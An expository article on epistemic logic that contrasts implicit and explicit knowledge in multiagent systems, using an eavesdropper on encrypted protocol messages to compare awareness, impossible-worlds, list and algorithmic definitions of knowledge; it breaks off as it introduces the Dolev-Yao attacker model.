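# Explicit and Implicit Knowledge in Multiagent Systems: What Parties Can Infer from Messages

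## Agents, messages and the problem with possible-worlds knowledge

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic concerned with knowledge and belief. Computer scientists use it to study multiagent systems, in which several parties each hold some information and learn more by exchanging messages. These parties, called agents, may be people, programs or machines, and they include eavesdroppers and attackers. Much of the work concerns cryptographic protocols, which are fixed sequences of encrypted messages that agents use to agree on a secret key or prove their identities to each other. Whether a protocol keeps a secret depends on what an attacker can come to know, so a logic of knowledge seems well suited to analyzing it.

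The standard definition of knowledge has a problem when messages are encrypted. Suppose Alice and Bob share a secret key. Alice picks a nonce, which is a random number meant for a single use, encrypts it with the key and sends the result to Bob. Eve taps the line and copies the message, but she does not have the key. Does Eve know the nonce?

Eve does not know Alice's nonce in the everyday sense, and the purpose of the encryption is to keep her from knowing it. But the message she has encrypts one particular nonce under one particular key. If no other nonce and key could have produced the same message, Eve's information determines which nonce Alice picked, even though she has no practical way to work it out. Logicians therefore distinguish implicit knowledge, which is whatever an agent's information determines, from explicit knowledge, which is what the agent can compute from that information.

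### Messages, local states and runs

Researchers usually make this exact with the multiagent-systems model from *Reasoning about Knowledge*, a 1995 textbook by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) adapted the model to cryptographic protocols.

Agents build messages from plaintexts (names, numbers, nonces) and keys. Joining m1 to m2 gives the message m1 · m2, and encrypting m with key k gives the message {m}_k. Both operations work on any message, so an encrypted message can contain a key or another encrypted message. Every key k has an inverse k⁻¹, and decrypting {m}_k with k⁻¹ returns m. In shared-key encryption, k and k⁻¹ are the same key. In public-key encryption, anyone may hold k, but only the intended recipient holds k⁻¹.

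Protocol analysts usually also assume there are no collisions, meaning that {m}_k and {m′}_k′ are the same message only if m = m′ and k = k′. Most real ciphers violate this assumption, and Halpern and Pucella's general model does not require it, but it keeps the example simple and can be dropped later.

An agent's local state is all the information the agent has at a given moment. For a poker player, it might consist of the cards in hand, the bets so far, and the fact that one opponent likes to bluff. For an agent in a protocol, it is mainly a history, an ordered list of the events the agent took part in: send(j, m) for sending message m to agent j, recv(m) for receiving m, and intercept(m) for an eavesdropper copying or catching m. The local state can also include keys the agent held from the start and a clock reading. Under Halpern and Pucella's weak conditions, a history starts empty and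 grows by at most one event at a time, so agents forget nothing, and an agent can receive only what some agent sent. Messages may get lost or arrive twice.

A global state consists of every agent's local state and the state of the environment, which includes anything else relevant that the agents' states don't contain. A run is one complete possible execution, a function that gives the global state at each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point (r, t) is the run r at time t, and r_i(t) is agent i's local state there. A system is a set of runs. The system for a protocol contains a run for every way the execution could go, covering each key the agents might be using, each nonce Alice might pick and each pattern of lost messages.

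### Evaluating K_i on four points

This model defines knowledge in terms of possible worlds. *Specifying Confidentiality* (Pucella, 2004) illustrates this with a witness who sees a murder in a library but does not notice the weapon. The murderer used a poker, but for all the witness can tell, it might have been a brick. The witness knows that a murder took place, because one took place in every situation the witness considers possible, but does not know that the weapon was a poker.

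A multiagent system gives "considers possible" an exact meaning. At the point (r, t), agent i considers possible every point at which i has the same local state. The local state is all that the agent has to go on, so nothing available to the agent could tell those points apart. The definition follows:

K_i φ is true at (r, t) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, t′) with r′_i(t′) = r_i(t).

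The formula K_i φ reads "agent i implicitly knows φ".

A cut-down version of Alice's message shows how the definition works. Let the nonce be either 17 or 58, and let Alice and Bob use the same key k in every run. Alice sends the encrypted nonce at time 1, Eve always gets a copy, and by time 2 the message has either reached Bob or got lost. Every agent can see a clock, so nobody confuses time 2 with any other time. The system then has four points at time 2:

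| Point | Alice's history | Bob's history | Eve's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 arrives | send(Bob, {17}_k) | recv({17}_k) | intercept({17}_k) |
| 17 lost | send(Bob, {17}_k) | empty | intercept({17}_k) |
| 58 arrives | send(Bob, {58}_k) | recv({58}_k) | intercept({58}_k) |
| 58 lost | send(Bob, {58}_k) | empty | intercept({58}_k) |

At "17 arrives", Alice has the same history as at "17 lost", so she considers both points possible. She knows that the nonce is 17 because it is 17 at both. She does not know whether Bob received the message because he has it at only one of them. Bob's history at "17 arrives" occurs at no other point, so he considers only that point possible and knows everything that is true there, including the fact that Alice does not know whether her message arrived. In symbols, K_B ¬K_A recv_B({17}_k). Knowledge about another agent's knowledge needs no additional definition.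 If the message had been lost, Bob's history would be empty, he would consider both "17 lost" and "58 lost" possible, and he would not know the nonce.

Eve's history is intercept({17}_k) at both "17 arrives" and "17 lost", and the nonce is 17 at both points. By the definition, Eve therefore knows that the nonce is 17, as Alice does, even though Eve has no key.

All runs of the toy system use the same key, but Eve would still implicitly know the nonce if we added runs with a second key k′. She might then intercept {17}_k, {17}_k′, {58}_k or {58}_k′, which are four different messages if there are no collisions. After intercepting {17}_k, she considers possible only points at which the nonce is 17 and Alice used k, so she implicitly knows both facts. The same holds for any number of keys, because each pair of nonce and key yields a different message. Trying every pair would therefore identify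 the one that produced the intercepted message, and K_E treats Eve as if she already had the result of that search. With 128-bit keys, the search would cover about 3 × 10^38 keys for each candidate nonce.

### Having a message

Protocol analysts mostly want to say that an agent knows a message, such as a nonce or a session key. K_i applies to statements, though, and a message is neither true nor false. Halpern and Pucella's way round this is a proposition, has_i(m), meaning that m occurs somewhere inside a message that agent i has received or intercepted. To define "inside", they use a submessage relation, written ≼, which is the smallest relation that satisfies these conditions:

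- m ≼ m;
- if m ≼ m1 or m ≼ m2, then m ≼ m1 · m2;
- if m ≼ m1, then m ≼ {m1}_k.

The proposition has_i(m) is true at a point if i's history there contains recv(m′) or intercept(m′) for some m′ with m ≼ m′. Since 17 ≼ 17, the last condition gives 17 ≼ {17}_k, so has_E(17) is true as soon as Eve intercepts {17}_k, even if she cannot decrypt it. The key k is not a submessage of {17}_k, because encrypting with a key does not put the key into the message.

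*Knowledge and Security* (Pucella, 2013) compares plaintexts to stones and encrypted messages to locked boxes. In this analogy, has_i(m) is true when the stone m is in a box that agent i is holding, locked or not.

So Eve has 17 in this weak sense, and she also knows that she has it. K_E has_E(17) is true if has_E(17) is true at every point where Eve has her present local state. Having the same local state means having the same history, so her history contains intercept({17}_k) at every such point, and has_E(17) is true at all of them.

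The argument assumes only that has_E(17) depends on Eve's local state alone, so it applies to any agent i and message m. Therefore has_i(m) and K_i has_i(m) are true at exactly the same points of every system.

Collisions do not help either. Halpern and Pucella let m ≼ m′ hold if m is a part of m′ under at least one possible way of taking m′ apart. Suppose {17}_k and {58}_k′ are the same message, and Alice might have used either key. Eve then no longer implicitly knows that the nonce is 17, since she also considers 58 possible. But has_E(17) and has_E(58) are both true, and she implicitly knows both.

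Because of this, the obvious way to state that a protocol keeps a secret fails. Halpern and Pucella's example is the Needham-Schroeder-Lowe protocol, which two agents use to confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob a nonce n_A and her name, encrypted with Bob's public key. Bob replies with n_A, his own nonce n_B and his name, encrypted with Alice's public key, and Alice returns n_B encrypted with Bob's. When Alice gets n_A back, she concludes that she is dealing with Bob, since only he could have decrypted her first message. That conclusion fails if anyone else has n_A, so an analyst needs to state that no adversary a knows this nonce. The obvious formula, ¬K_a has_a(n_A), becomes false as soon as the adversary intercepts either of the two encrypted messages that contain n_A. By this test, no protocol can send a secret over a tapped line, even with an unbreakable cipher.

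### Logical omniscience

Eve's unearned knowledge is an instance of logical omniscience, the wider problem that an agent implicitly knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella trace the problem to an axiom and a rule of inference that hold for K_i. The axiom is (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ K_i ψ, and the rule is to infer K_i φ from φ.

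Both follow from the definition. Suppose agent i knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ. Then φ and φ ⇒ ψ are both true at every point i considers possible, so ψ is true at every one of them, which is what K_i ψ means. The rule holds because a statement true at every point is true at the points i considers possible.

Possible-worlds models can give absurd results because they assume that agents know everything that follows from what they know. In *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) point out that an agent who knows today's date, the day of the week and the rules for leap years also knows on which day July 26, 5018 will fall. The idealisation is harmless for many purposes, and they consider it useful in distributed computing and economics. But it ignores the computational limits that cryptography depends on, since ciphers protect secrets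 only because attackers cannot carry out certain computations in a reasonable time.

An obvious repair is to change which points an agent considers possible. One could stipulate that Eve, who has no key, cannot tell {17}_k from {58}_k. At "17 arrives" she would then also consider "58 arrives" possible. Since has_E(17) is false there, K_E has_E(17) would be false, as it should be. This gives the right result for the nonce, and some protocol analysts have used it.

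Logical omniscience remains, however, whichever relation we choose. The two checks above did not depend on which points the agent considers possible, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues accordingly list both principles as valid in every class of models they consider. Let N be a number of several hundred digits, the product of two large primes p and q. Since p divides N at every point of every system, Eve implicitly knows that it does, however many points she cannot tell apart. If N is part of Bob's public key in RSA, a cipher that is secure only as long as nobody can factor such numbers, then Eve needs only p to work out his private key. A coarser relation can leave Eve ignorant of what Alice chose, but she will still implicitly know the factors of N.

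### A second operator

The distinction between explicit and implicit knowledge is older than its use in security. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the usual starting point of modern epistemic logic, defined knowledge through possible worlds. Hintikka also considered reading the knowledge operator as covering what follows from an agent's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, though he did not favour that reading.

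Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, argued that possible-worlds belief was the wrong foundation for the knowledge bases of artificial intelligence, and proposed a separate logic for explicit belief that was also easier to compute with. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted two accounts of what it means for a machine to know a fact. On the prevailing account, the machine's state must contain a sentence expressing the fact, or sentences from which the machine's rules can derive it. Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, analyses knowledge as a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment over time. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, treats the stored-sentence account as an instance of explicit knowledge and the situated-automata account as an instance of implicit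 knowledge.

In 1990, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses used "implicit knowledge" to mean what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. Logicians now call this distributed knowledge.

The logic that Halpern and Pucella apply to protocols keeps K_i and adds a second operator, X_i. The formula X_i φ reads "agent i explicitly knows φ", or "agent i can compute φ", and it is true at a point when agent i's procedure establishes φ from i's local state there. Logicians specify this procedure in several ways. Eve's might, for example, open an encrypted message only with a key she has. Since the truth of X_i φ depends on what the procedure does with one local state, and not on what is true at other points, explicit knowledge need not be closed under consequence. An agent can explicitly know φ, and that φ implies ψ, without explicitly knowing ψ. Secrecy of the nonce becomes ¬X_E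 has_E(17), meaning that Eve cannot establish that she has 17. If Eve uses the procedure just described, both this formula and K_E has_E(17) are true in the four-point system.

With X_i available, one could ask why anybody should keep K_i. The reason is that honest agents need assurances about what an attacker cannot do, and an assurance has to cover every situation that the agent is unable to rule out. Pucella's example of a property that needs both operators is that an agent A knows that the adversary cannot compute the secret. For Alice, Eve and the nonce 17, it is

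K_A ¬X_E has_E(17),

or, read aloud, "Alice knows that Eve cannot compute the nonce". At "17 arrives", Alice considers "17 arrives" and "17 lost" possible. Eve has the same local state at both, intercept({17}_k) and no key, and her procedure does not get her to 17 from there. So ¬X_E has_E(17) is true at both points, and the formula holds.

If the system also contains a run in which Eve stole k beforehand without Alice noticing, Alice must count that run as possible, because her history in it is the same as before. In that run Eve decrypts the message, so X_E has_E(17) is true. The formula K_A ¬X_E has_E(17) is therefore false at "17 arrives" too. Nobody has stolen anything there and Eve still cannot compute the nonce, but Alice no longer knows that her secret is safe.

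## Ways to define explicit knowledge

Pucella points out that explicit knowledge has no standard model, unlike implicit knowledge, for which the standard model is the system of runs and points. The definitions of X_i all add something to the runs, such as a list of sentences or a program, and differ mainly in what they add.

Two examples help to compare the definitions. In the first, Eve has intercepted {17}_k but does not have the key, so X_E has_E(17) should be false. The second concerns N, the number in Bob's public key. Suppose its smaller prime factor ends in the digit 7. Eve implicitly knows this, as she does every fact of arithmetic, but she has no feasible way to work it out.

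### Lists and rules

The most direct way to define explicit knowledge is to list it. The modeller gives each agent a set of formulas at each point, and X_i φ is true there if φ is in agent i's set. For example, Eve's set can contain has_E({17}_k) but not has_E(17). The set need not contain logical truths or the consequences of its members, so the agent need not be logically omniscient. But the agent can also know φ ∧ ψ without knowing ψ ∧ φ, or know both φ and ¬φ. The modeller also has to decide every entry in advance, so nobody can use the model to discover what the agent knows. For this reason Halpern and Pucella, following *Reasoning about Knowledge*, regard the list as only a representation of knowledge.

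*A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, a revised version of Kurt Konolige's 1984 Stanford thesis, gives an agent a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules. The agent explicitly knows whatever it can derive from the base with the rules. The rules should never lead from truths to falsehoods, but they may be incomplete. For example, an agent whose only rule is modus ponens (from φ and φ ⇒ ψ, infer ψ) knows q if its base contains p and p ⇒ q. If its base instead contains only p and ¬q ⇒ ¬p, it does not know q, although q still follows logically.

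The deduction model handles the nonce well, since Eve's rules can let her decrypt a message only with the right key. It does worse with N. If Eve's rules cover ordinary arithmetic, a fairly short derivation shows that the smaller factor ends in 7 by multiplying the two primes together and checking that each is prime. Eve could not find this derivation without first finding the primes, but the definition requires only that it exist.

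### Situations and impossible worlds

Another option is to keep the possible-worlds definition but replace the worlds. Levesque used situations, which can leave a sentence undecided or support both it and its negation. An agent explicitly believes φ if every situation it considers possible supports φ. It implicitly believes φ if φ is true at every ordinary world compatible with at least one of those situations.

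Agents in Levesque's model need not believe p ∨ ¬p, since a situation can leave p undecided. They can also believe p and ¬p ∨ q without believing q, because a situation that supports both p and ¬p supports ¬p ∨ q whether or not it supports q. However, as Sedlár and Vigiani explain, explicit belief is closed under a weaker logic called first-degree entailment, and critics have objected to this. An agent who believes p ∧ (q ∨ r) automatically believes (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r), and this holds for formulas of any length. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, later extended Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs.

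Veikko Rantala's impossible worlds give the modeller more freedom. The agent may consider worlds where the laws of logic or arithmetic fail, and the modeller lists which formulas are true at each of these worlds. X_i φ holds if φ is true at every world the agent considers, possible or impossible.

Impossible worlds give a natural way to represent ignorance. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats logical omniscience as a problem for representing ignorance as well as knowledge. Eve is ignorant in the ordinary sense that, for all she can tell, the smaller factor of N might end in 3 or in 7. It ends in 7 at every possible world, so possible worlds alone cannot represent her state of mind, but we can represent it by adding an impossible world where the factor ends in 3.

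The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to add. If Eve understands multiplication, it is unclear how she could imagine a world where a number has different factors. Halpern and Pucella answer that people describe a set of worlds by a condition, rather than building and inspecting each world, and so include some impossible ones without noticing.

Suppose an agent cares whether each of k numbers is prime. Each combination of prime and composite is a world, so there are 2^k worlds, and all but one are impossible. A simple test removes the obviously impossible ones. It might establish that 3 is prime but not that 2^24036583 − 1, which has more than seven million digits, is prime. As the agent computes more, the test gets stronger and the set of worlds shrinks.

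The same method covers large sets of rules. If one rule in a database permits female students to play a sport and another forbids female faculty to play it, someone who reads the rules quickly may not notice that a woman could be both a student and on the faculty. Worlds with such a woman are impossible, since the rules both permit and forbid her to play.

### Awareness

In the awareness logic of the same 1985 paper, Fagin and Halpern left the worlds alone and added a filter. Each agent has an awareness set of formulas at each point, and

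X_i φ is true if and only if K_i φ is true and φ is in agent i's awareness set.

An agent can therefore explicitly know only what follows from its information. K_E has_E(17) is true in the four-point system, so a modeller who wants X_E has_E(17) to be false leaves has_E(17) out of Eve's set.

The modeller also decides what awareness means. Economists usually treat it as awareness of concepts, so an agent is aware of a formula if it is aware of every basic proposition in it. This definition suits an agent who has never thought of something, as in Halpern and Pucella's example of a person who considers the outcomes of a military attack but cannot imagine some of them.

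This definition does not suit an agent with limited computing power. Suppose an agent explicitly knows p and p ⇒ q. It then implicitly knows q, and it is aware of q because q occurs in p ⇒ q, so it explicitly knows q. The agent is therefore logically omniscient about everything it can express. Eve understands primes and digits, so she would explicitly know the last digit of the smaller factor. To avoid this, the modeller has to read "aware of φ" as something like "has worked out φ", and then has to explain how Eve's set came about, just as with the list.

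Awareness logics also have trouble expressing Alice's suspicion that there is some attack on her protocol that she has not thought of. Halpern and Rêgo point out in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* that the standard logics cannot express this unless there is a particular fact that she knows she is unaware of. They extend Fagin and Halpern's logic with quantifiers, so that a formula can refer to some unspecified fact.

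In the more recent logic of *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), explicit knowledge implies both implicit knowledge and awareness, but an agent can have both without having explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is always true, and agents explicitly know what they explicitly know. They do not always explicitly know what they do not know, since an agent never explicitly knows that it is unaware of a given proposition.

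If an agent in this logic is aware of every proposition, however, its explicit and implicit knowledge coincide. Like the economists' logic, it therefore describes agents who lack concepts. It would still imply that Eve, who lacks only computing power, explicitly knows the digit.

### Knowledge algorithms

Eve's problem is computational, so the most direct way to model it is to give her an algorithm, as Halpern, Moses and Vardi propose in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994). A knowledge algorithm takes a formula φ and agent i's local data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". X_i φ is true if the algorithm returns "Yes".

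"No" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false. "?" means that the agent cannot compute whether it knows φ. Both answers make X_i φ false, so the logic of *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* cannot distinguish them.

Halpern and colleagues include the algorithm in the agent's local state because they conclude that having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it. At any given point, either an algorithm that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" gives the right answer about φ. The agent could run both, but that does not help unless it knows which to trust.

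An agent's local state consists of an algorithm and local data. In blackjack, a card counter may differ from a novice in both, remembering more cards and using a better method to decide whether to draw. The modeller can sometimes choose which part something belongs to. For example, a decryption key can count as data or as part of the decryption program.

An agent always implicitly knows which facts it explicitly knows, because its local state includes the algorithm. At every point it considers possible, it has the same algorithm and data, so it gets the same answers.

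The definition does not require the algorithm's answers to be correct. Suppose Eve's algorithm answers "Yes" whenever it is asked whether she has a number. At "17 arrives" it answers "Yes" for 58, so X_E has_E(58) is true. But Eve has never received 58 in any form, so has_E(58) and K_E has_E(58) are both false. Without a further condition, X_i φ therefore does not imply K_i φ. It expresses what the agent believes, which may be wrong.

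The further condition is soundness. An algorithm is sound for agent i in a system if the following holds for every formula φ and every point at which i uses the algorithm:

- if it answers "Yes" to φ, then K_i φ is true;
- if it answers "No" to φ, then K_i φ is false.

If the algorithm is sound, X_i φ implies K_i φ, and K_i φ implies φ, so the agent explicitly knows only truths. A sound algorithm need not be useful, since one that always answers "?" is sound.

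An algorithm that cannot open {17}_k must answer "?" rather than "No" to has_E(17), because K_E has_E(17) is true. Failing to extract the nonce shows nothing about what Eve's information determines.

An algorithm is complete if it always answers "Yes" or "No". If it is also sound, X_i and K_i coincide, which is too strong a requirement for most agents. Halpern and colleagues therefore also define completeness for a limited set of formulas and local data, because a program that tests for three facts needs definite answers only about those three, and only when it tests for them.

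Sound algorithms also provide the explanation that awareness sets lacked. We can count an agent as aware of φ if its algorithm answers "Yes" or "No" to φ. If the agent implicitly knows φ and is aware of it, a sound algorithm must answer "Yes", since it cannot answer "No". X_i φ is then equivalent to K_i φ together with awareness of φ, which is Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge.

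Halpern and colleagues show that several other proposals fit as well. Konolige's agent can be modeled as having an algorithm that searches for a derivation from the base set, if that set is finite and some procedure can always decide whether a derivation exists. In the step logics of Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis, an agent draws one inference per time step, and its algorithm checks whether it has already derived φ.

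A knowledge base can use Levesque's logic to answer queries quickly. After learning κ, it answers a query φ with "Yes" if explicit belief in κ guarantees explicit belief in φ, and with "?" otherwise. If both are propositional formulas in conjunctive normal form (an "and" of "or"s), the check takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the formulas' length. Every "Yes" is correct, but the answer is "?" for some formulas that do follow from κ, and no known polynomial-time algorithm identifies all of them without error.

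Halpern and colleagues argue that designers of distributed systems often mean explicit knowledge when they say that an agent knows something. A designer might say that agent A stops resending a message to agent B once A knows that B has received it. In practice, A stops when B's acknowledgement arrives. Suppose that before then A receives a message from a third agent, C, that C could have sent only after B had the original message. A then implicitly knows that B has the original message, but A's program does not check for this, so it keeps resending.

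The algorithmic approach has two drawbacks. First, each computation has to finish within one time step of the run, so the modeller has to spread a longer one over several local states. Second, the algorithm only evaluates the formulas it is given. If Eve is asked whether p divides N, she can do the division and immediately answer "Yes", but her difficulty is that nobody has told her p. An analyst therefore has to be careful with formulas that contain the answer, such as "p divides N".

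### Which notion comes first

In the awareness approach, and in the algorithmic approach with sound algorithms, the runs determine implicit knowledge, and explicit knowledge is a subset of it. Another approach starts with the agent's explicit beliefs and defines implicit belief as whatever follows from them.

Emiliano Lorini's belief-base logics take the second approach. *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, by Lorini and Romero, defines an agent's explicit beliefs as the facts in its belief base, and its implicit beliefs as the facts deducible from that base. The worlds an agent considers possible are those where everything in its base is true, so the modeller does not have to specify them separately. The base need not be closed under any inference rule, so an agent need not explicitly believe everything that follows from its explicit beliefs.

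The awareness and belief-base approaches are formally related. In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, Lorini and Song (2022) compute an agent's awareness from its belief base. They also translate a logic of propositional awareness into their belief-base logic, and that logic into Fagin and Halpern's general awareness logic. Both translations increase formula length at most polynomially.

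A system of runs and a belief-base logic can still disagree about what Eve knows implicitly. In the system of runs, she implicitly knows that Alice's nonce is 17 even if she has no stored sentences. In a belief-base logic, suppose her base contains only the fact that she intercepted a certain string of bits. Nothing about the nonce follows from this. She implicitly believes that it is 17 only if her base also contains enough facts about how the cipher works to rule out every other nonce. To model an attacker with unlimited computing power, an analyst would have to write all these facts into the base, whereas the set of possible runs already reflects them.

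Another difference is that φ is true whenever K_i φ holds, because an agent's actual point is among the ones it considers possible. Implicit knowledge defined from explicit knowledge may lack this guarantee, even though valid rules lead from truths only to truths. In *On the factivity of implicit intersubjective knowledge*, Giordani (2014) proves that in a dynamic logic of what agents know about one another, implicit knowledge cannot be both whatever logical rules derive from explicit knowledge and guaranteed true. Someone who wants both properties therefore cannot simply carry over the definition from a logic with one agent. Giordani also rejects the definition of explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness, and proposes a different semantics in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*.

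### Comparing four approaches

Halpern and Pucella compared lists, awareness, impossible worlds and algorithms, looking first at what each approach can express. They start from a known result for a single agent. For any finite set of formulas, even an incoherent one, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those formulas.

The result relies on extreme cases that both models allow. In the awareness model, the agent considers no worlds possible. Every formula is then trivially true at all the worlds the agent considers possible, so the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows. In the impossible-worlds model, the agent considers a single impossible world, where exactly the chosen formulas are true.

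The approaches come apart once the agent has to consider at least one genuinely possible world:

| Approach | Can the agent know both φ and ¬φ? | Can it know that it knows ψ without knowing ψ? | Can its probabilities for φ and ¬φ fail to add up to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Yes | Yes | Not compared |
| Algorithm, not required to be sound | Yes | Yes | Not compared |
| Awareness | No | Yes | No |
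| Impossible worlds | No | No | Yes |

Lists and unrestricted algorithms are unaffected because they do not depend on the worlds. A sound algorithm rules out both the contradiction and the oddity about ψ, since it answers "Yes" only to what is true at every world the agent considers. Awareness rules out the contradiction, because φ and ¬φ would both have to be true at the possible world, but the oddity can still arise because an agent's awareness set may differ from one world to another. In a system of runs and points, agents always consider their actual point possible, so the difference between awareness and impossible worlds disappears, and the only law about knowledge in either approach is that whatever the agent knows is true.

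Awareness models and impossible-worlds models differ again once probability is added. The probability of a formula is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. Since 2^24036583 − 1 is prime, it is prime at every possible world, so an awareness model has to give that fact probability 1. Leaving the fact out of the agent's awareness set prevents the agent from knowing it but does not change its probability. This is reasonable if the probability is meant to be objective.

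Assigning probability 0 or 1 to whether a number is prime is wrong if the probability is meant to be the agent's own estimate, because a person who has not tested the number might reasonably say one half. An impossible-worlds model can represent this estimate by giving probability one half to worlds where the number is composite. It can also give φ and ¬φ probabilities that add up to more than 1, if both are true at some impossible world, or to less than 1, if neither is. The only remaining constraint on a single formula is that its probability lies between 0 and 1.

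Halpern and Pucella advise choosing an approach based on why the agent fails to know something. If the agent lacks a concept, a model with awareness built up from basic propositions works well and is about as easy to construct as an ordinary possible-worlds model.

If the agent lacks computing power, the choice of definition depends on how much the analyst knows about the agent's computation. An algorithm is natural when the analyst can describe the computation, as with an attacker who has a fixed set of decryption abilities. If Alice thinks Eve may be using one of a few algorithms, the model can give Eve different algorithms in different states. If Alice has no idea how Eve works and cares only whether Eve has decrypted the message, Halpern and Pucella recommend a list or an awareness model, with some worlds where Eve is aware of the message's content, others where she is not, and a probability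 for each group.

They prefer impossible worlds when no particular algorithm is involved, as when Alice wonders whether a large number n is prime. If n is prime, the awareness model can have a single world, where n is prime and Alice is unaware of it. This model correctly implies that she does not know that n is prime, but for the wrong reason, since in the model she never considers it possible that n is composite. Impossible worlds come closer to describing how things look to Alice, while an awareness model describes her from the modeller's point of view. Adding an algorithm to the model would change "Alice knows that n is prime" to "Alice knows that n is prime according to this test".

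For protocol analysis, these considerations mostly favour using algorithms to define explicit knowledge. A security claim is always relative to what an attacker can do, and an algorithm specifies those abilities. The probabilistic results matter when an attacker estimates or guesses a secret, because in an awareness model the attacker's probabilities are already consistent with every logical truth.

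### Having a key and knowing whose it is

All of these definitions apply X_i to statements. An attacker also holds things, such as keys, and holding a key is different from knowing a fact about it. Eve may have copied a 128-bit string without knowing that it is Alice's key.

Syverson (1990), in *A Logic for the Analysis of Cryptographic Protocols*, uses separate notation for knowing a string and knowing a fact. C_i(x) means that agent i knows the string x, in that i can recognise or produce it, and S_i φ means that i knows that φ is true. The letters come from the French verbs *connaître* (to be acquainted with) and *savoir* (to know that something is the case). If k is the key of a user named Saul, C_i(k) is true when i can produce k, whereas S_i applied to "k is Saul's key" is true when i knows that k is Saul's.

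The semantics uses possible worlds that contain different strings. C_i(x) is true at a world if that world and every world i cannot distinguish from it contain x. If only some of those worlds contain x, i cannot tell whether x is present, so i does not know x.

Syverson considered defining C_i in terms of S_i, for example as knowing that x exists, but rejected the idea. In this semantics such a formula is either true or undefined, never false, so it could not express that an attacker lacks a key. Changing the meaning of S_i could fix this, but it would remove the difference between failing to know that a sentence is true and failing to recognise it as meaningful, which Syverson wants to keep. A protocol is fairly safe if an attacker does not know that k is Louie's key, and safer still if the attacker does not know k at all, since the attacker then has more left to find out.

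One rule connects knowing a fact with knowing a string. If i knows that φ, then i knows every string that φ mentions by name, so knowing that k is Saul's key entails knowing k. The converse does not hold, so Eve can have the key without knowing whose it is.

Another axiom covers decryption. If y is the encryption of z, and i knows both the right decryption key and that y is an encrypted message, then i knows z. The axiom requires i to know that y is encrypted because someone who mistakes a ciphertext for random noise has no reason to try decrypting it.

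The distinction between having a string and knowing a fact about it is separate from the one between implicit and explicit knowledge. Syverson deliberately set logical omniscience aside, and suggested reading C_i(x) as "i has enough information to recognise or produce x" and S_i φ as "i has the information that φ". Both readings concern information, not computation. The logic with K_i and X_i can express implicit and explicit knowledge both of having a string and of facts about it. If Eve has copied Alice's key k in the clear, her algorithm can establish X_E has_E(k). But if k is Bob's key in some run compatible with her history, she does not implicitly know that k is Alice's key, so no sound algorithm can give her explicit knowledge of it.

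Syverson's rule from facts to strings does not carry over to has_i, because has_i(m) requires agent i to have received or intercepted a message containing m. Suppose Alice's faulty program picks 17 as the nonce in every run. Eve then implicitly knows the nonce at time 0, before anyone has sent a message, although has_E(17) is false. Her algorithm might contain the fact that the nonce is always 17, in which case she also knows it explicitly. If her algorithm is sound, ¬X_E has_E(17) is still true, so a secrecy claim written this way can hold even when Eve can predict the nonce.

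## Explicit knowledge as what can be derived from observations

Because knowledge algorithms can represent almost any attacker, X_i satisfies hardly any logical laws under the general definition. An algorithm may answer "Yes" to some formulas and "?" to others in any pattern, so if Eve explicitly knows φ, nothing follows about what else she explicitly knows. To prove anything about her, an analyst has to examine her particular algorithm.

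In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella considers only algorithms that search for a derivation in a fixed set of rules. The agent reasons much as in Konolige's deduction model, and each rule gives a law for X_i. The modeller need not supply a base set of sentences, because the agent starts from its observations, the facts it can read directly off its local state. These observations also determine which states the agent can tell apart, so implicit and explicit knowledge both depend on them.

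### States, observations and rules

With a single agent, K and X need no subscript. A state is a pair (e, O), where O is the finite set of observations the agent has made and e is the environment, which covers everything else. A state does not include a run or a time. Since O is a set, the order and repetition of observations do not matter.

A model consists of a set of states, an assignment of true or false to every basic fact at each state, and a deductive system D, which is a set of rules. The rule t1, …, tn ▷ t lets the agent derive t once it has derived t1 to tn. A deduction is a finite list in which every entry either is a starting fact or follows from earlier entries by a rule. Rules can contain variables, so a single rule covers all messages and keys.

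Three operators connect the agent to its state:

- Ob(p) is true at (e, O) if p is in O.
- K φ is true at (e, O) if φ is true at every state with the same set O.
- X φ is true at (e, O) if the agent can derive φ with the rules of D, starting from ob(p) for each p in O.

In the last clause, ob(p) represents the formula Ob(p) inside the deductive system. Similarly, not, and, know and xknow represent ¬, ∧, K and X. The agent has no built-in understanding of these symbols, so it may be able to derive and(φ, ψ) but not φ, unless one of its rules allows the step.

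An agent starts from facts of the form ob(p), meaning that it has observed p. Pucella distinguishes ob(p) from p because an agent can observe something false. The agent therefore needs a rule to derive "Alice is holding an apple" from "I observed that Alice is holding an apple".

### The Dolev-Yao rules

Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced the standard model of a protocol attacker in 1983. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) sets out its assumptions. The model treats messages as indivisible values, not strings of bits. All traffic passes through the adversary, who can read, alter and redirect it. The adversary can decrypt only with the right keys, can build new messages only from keys and messages it already has, and does no statistical or other code-breaking.

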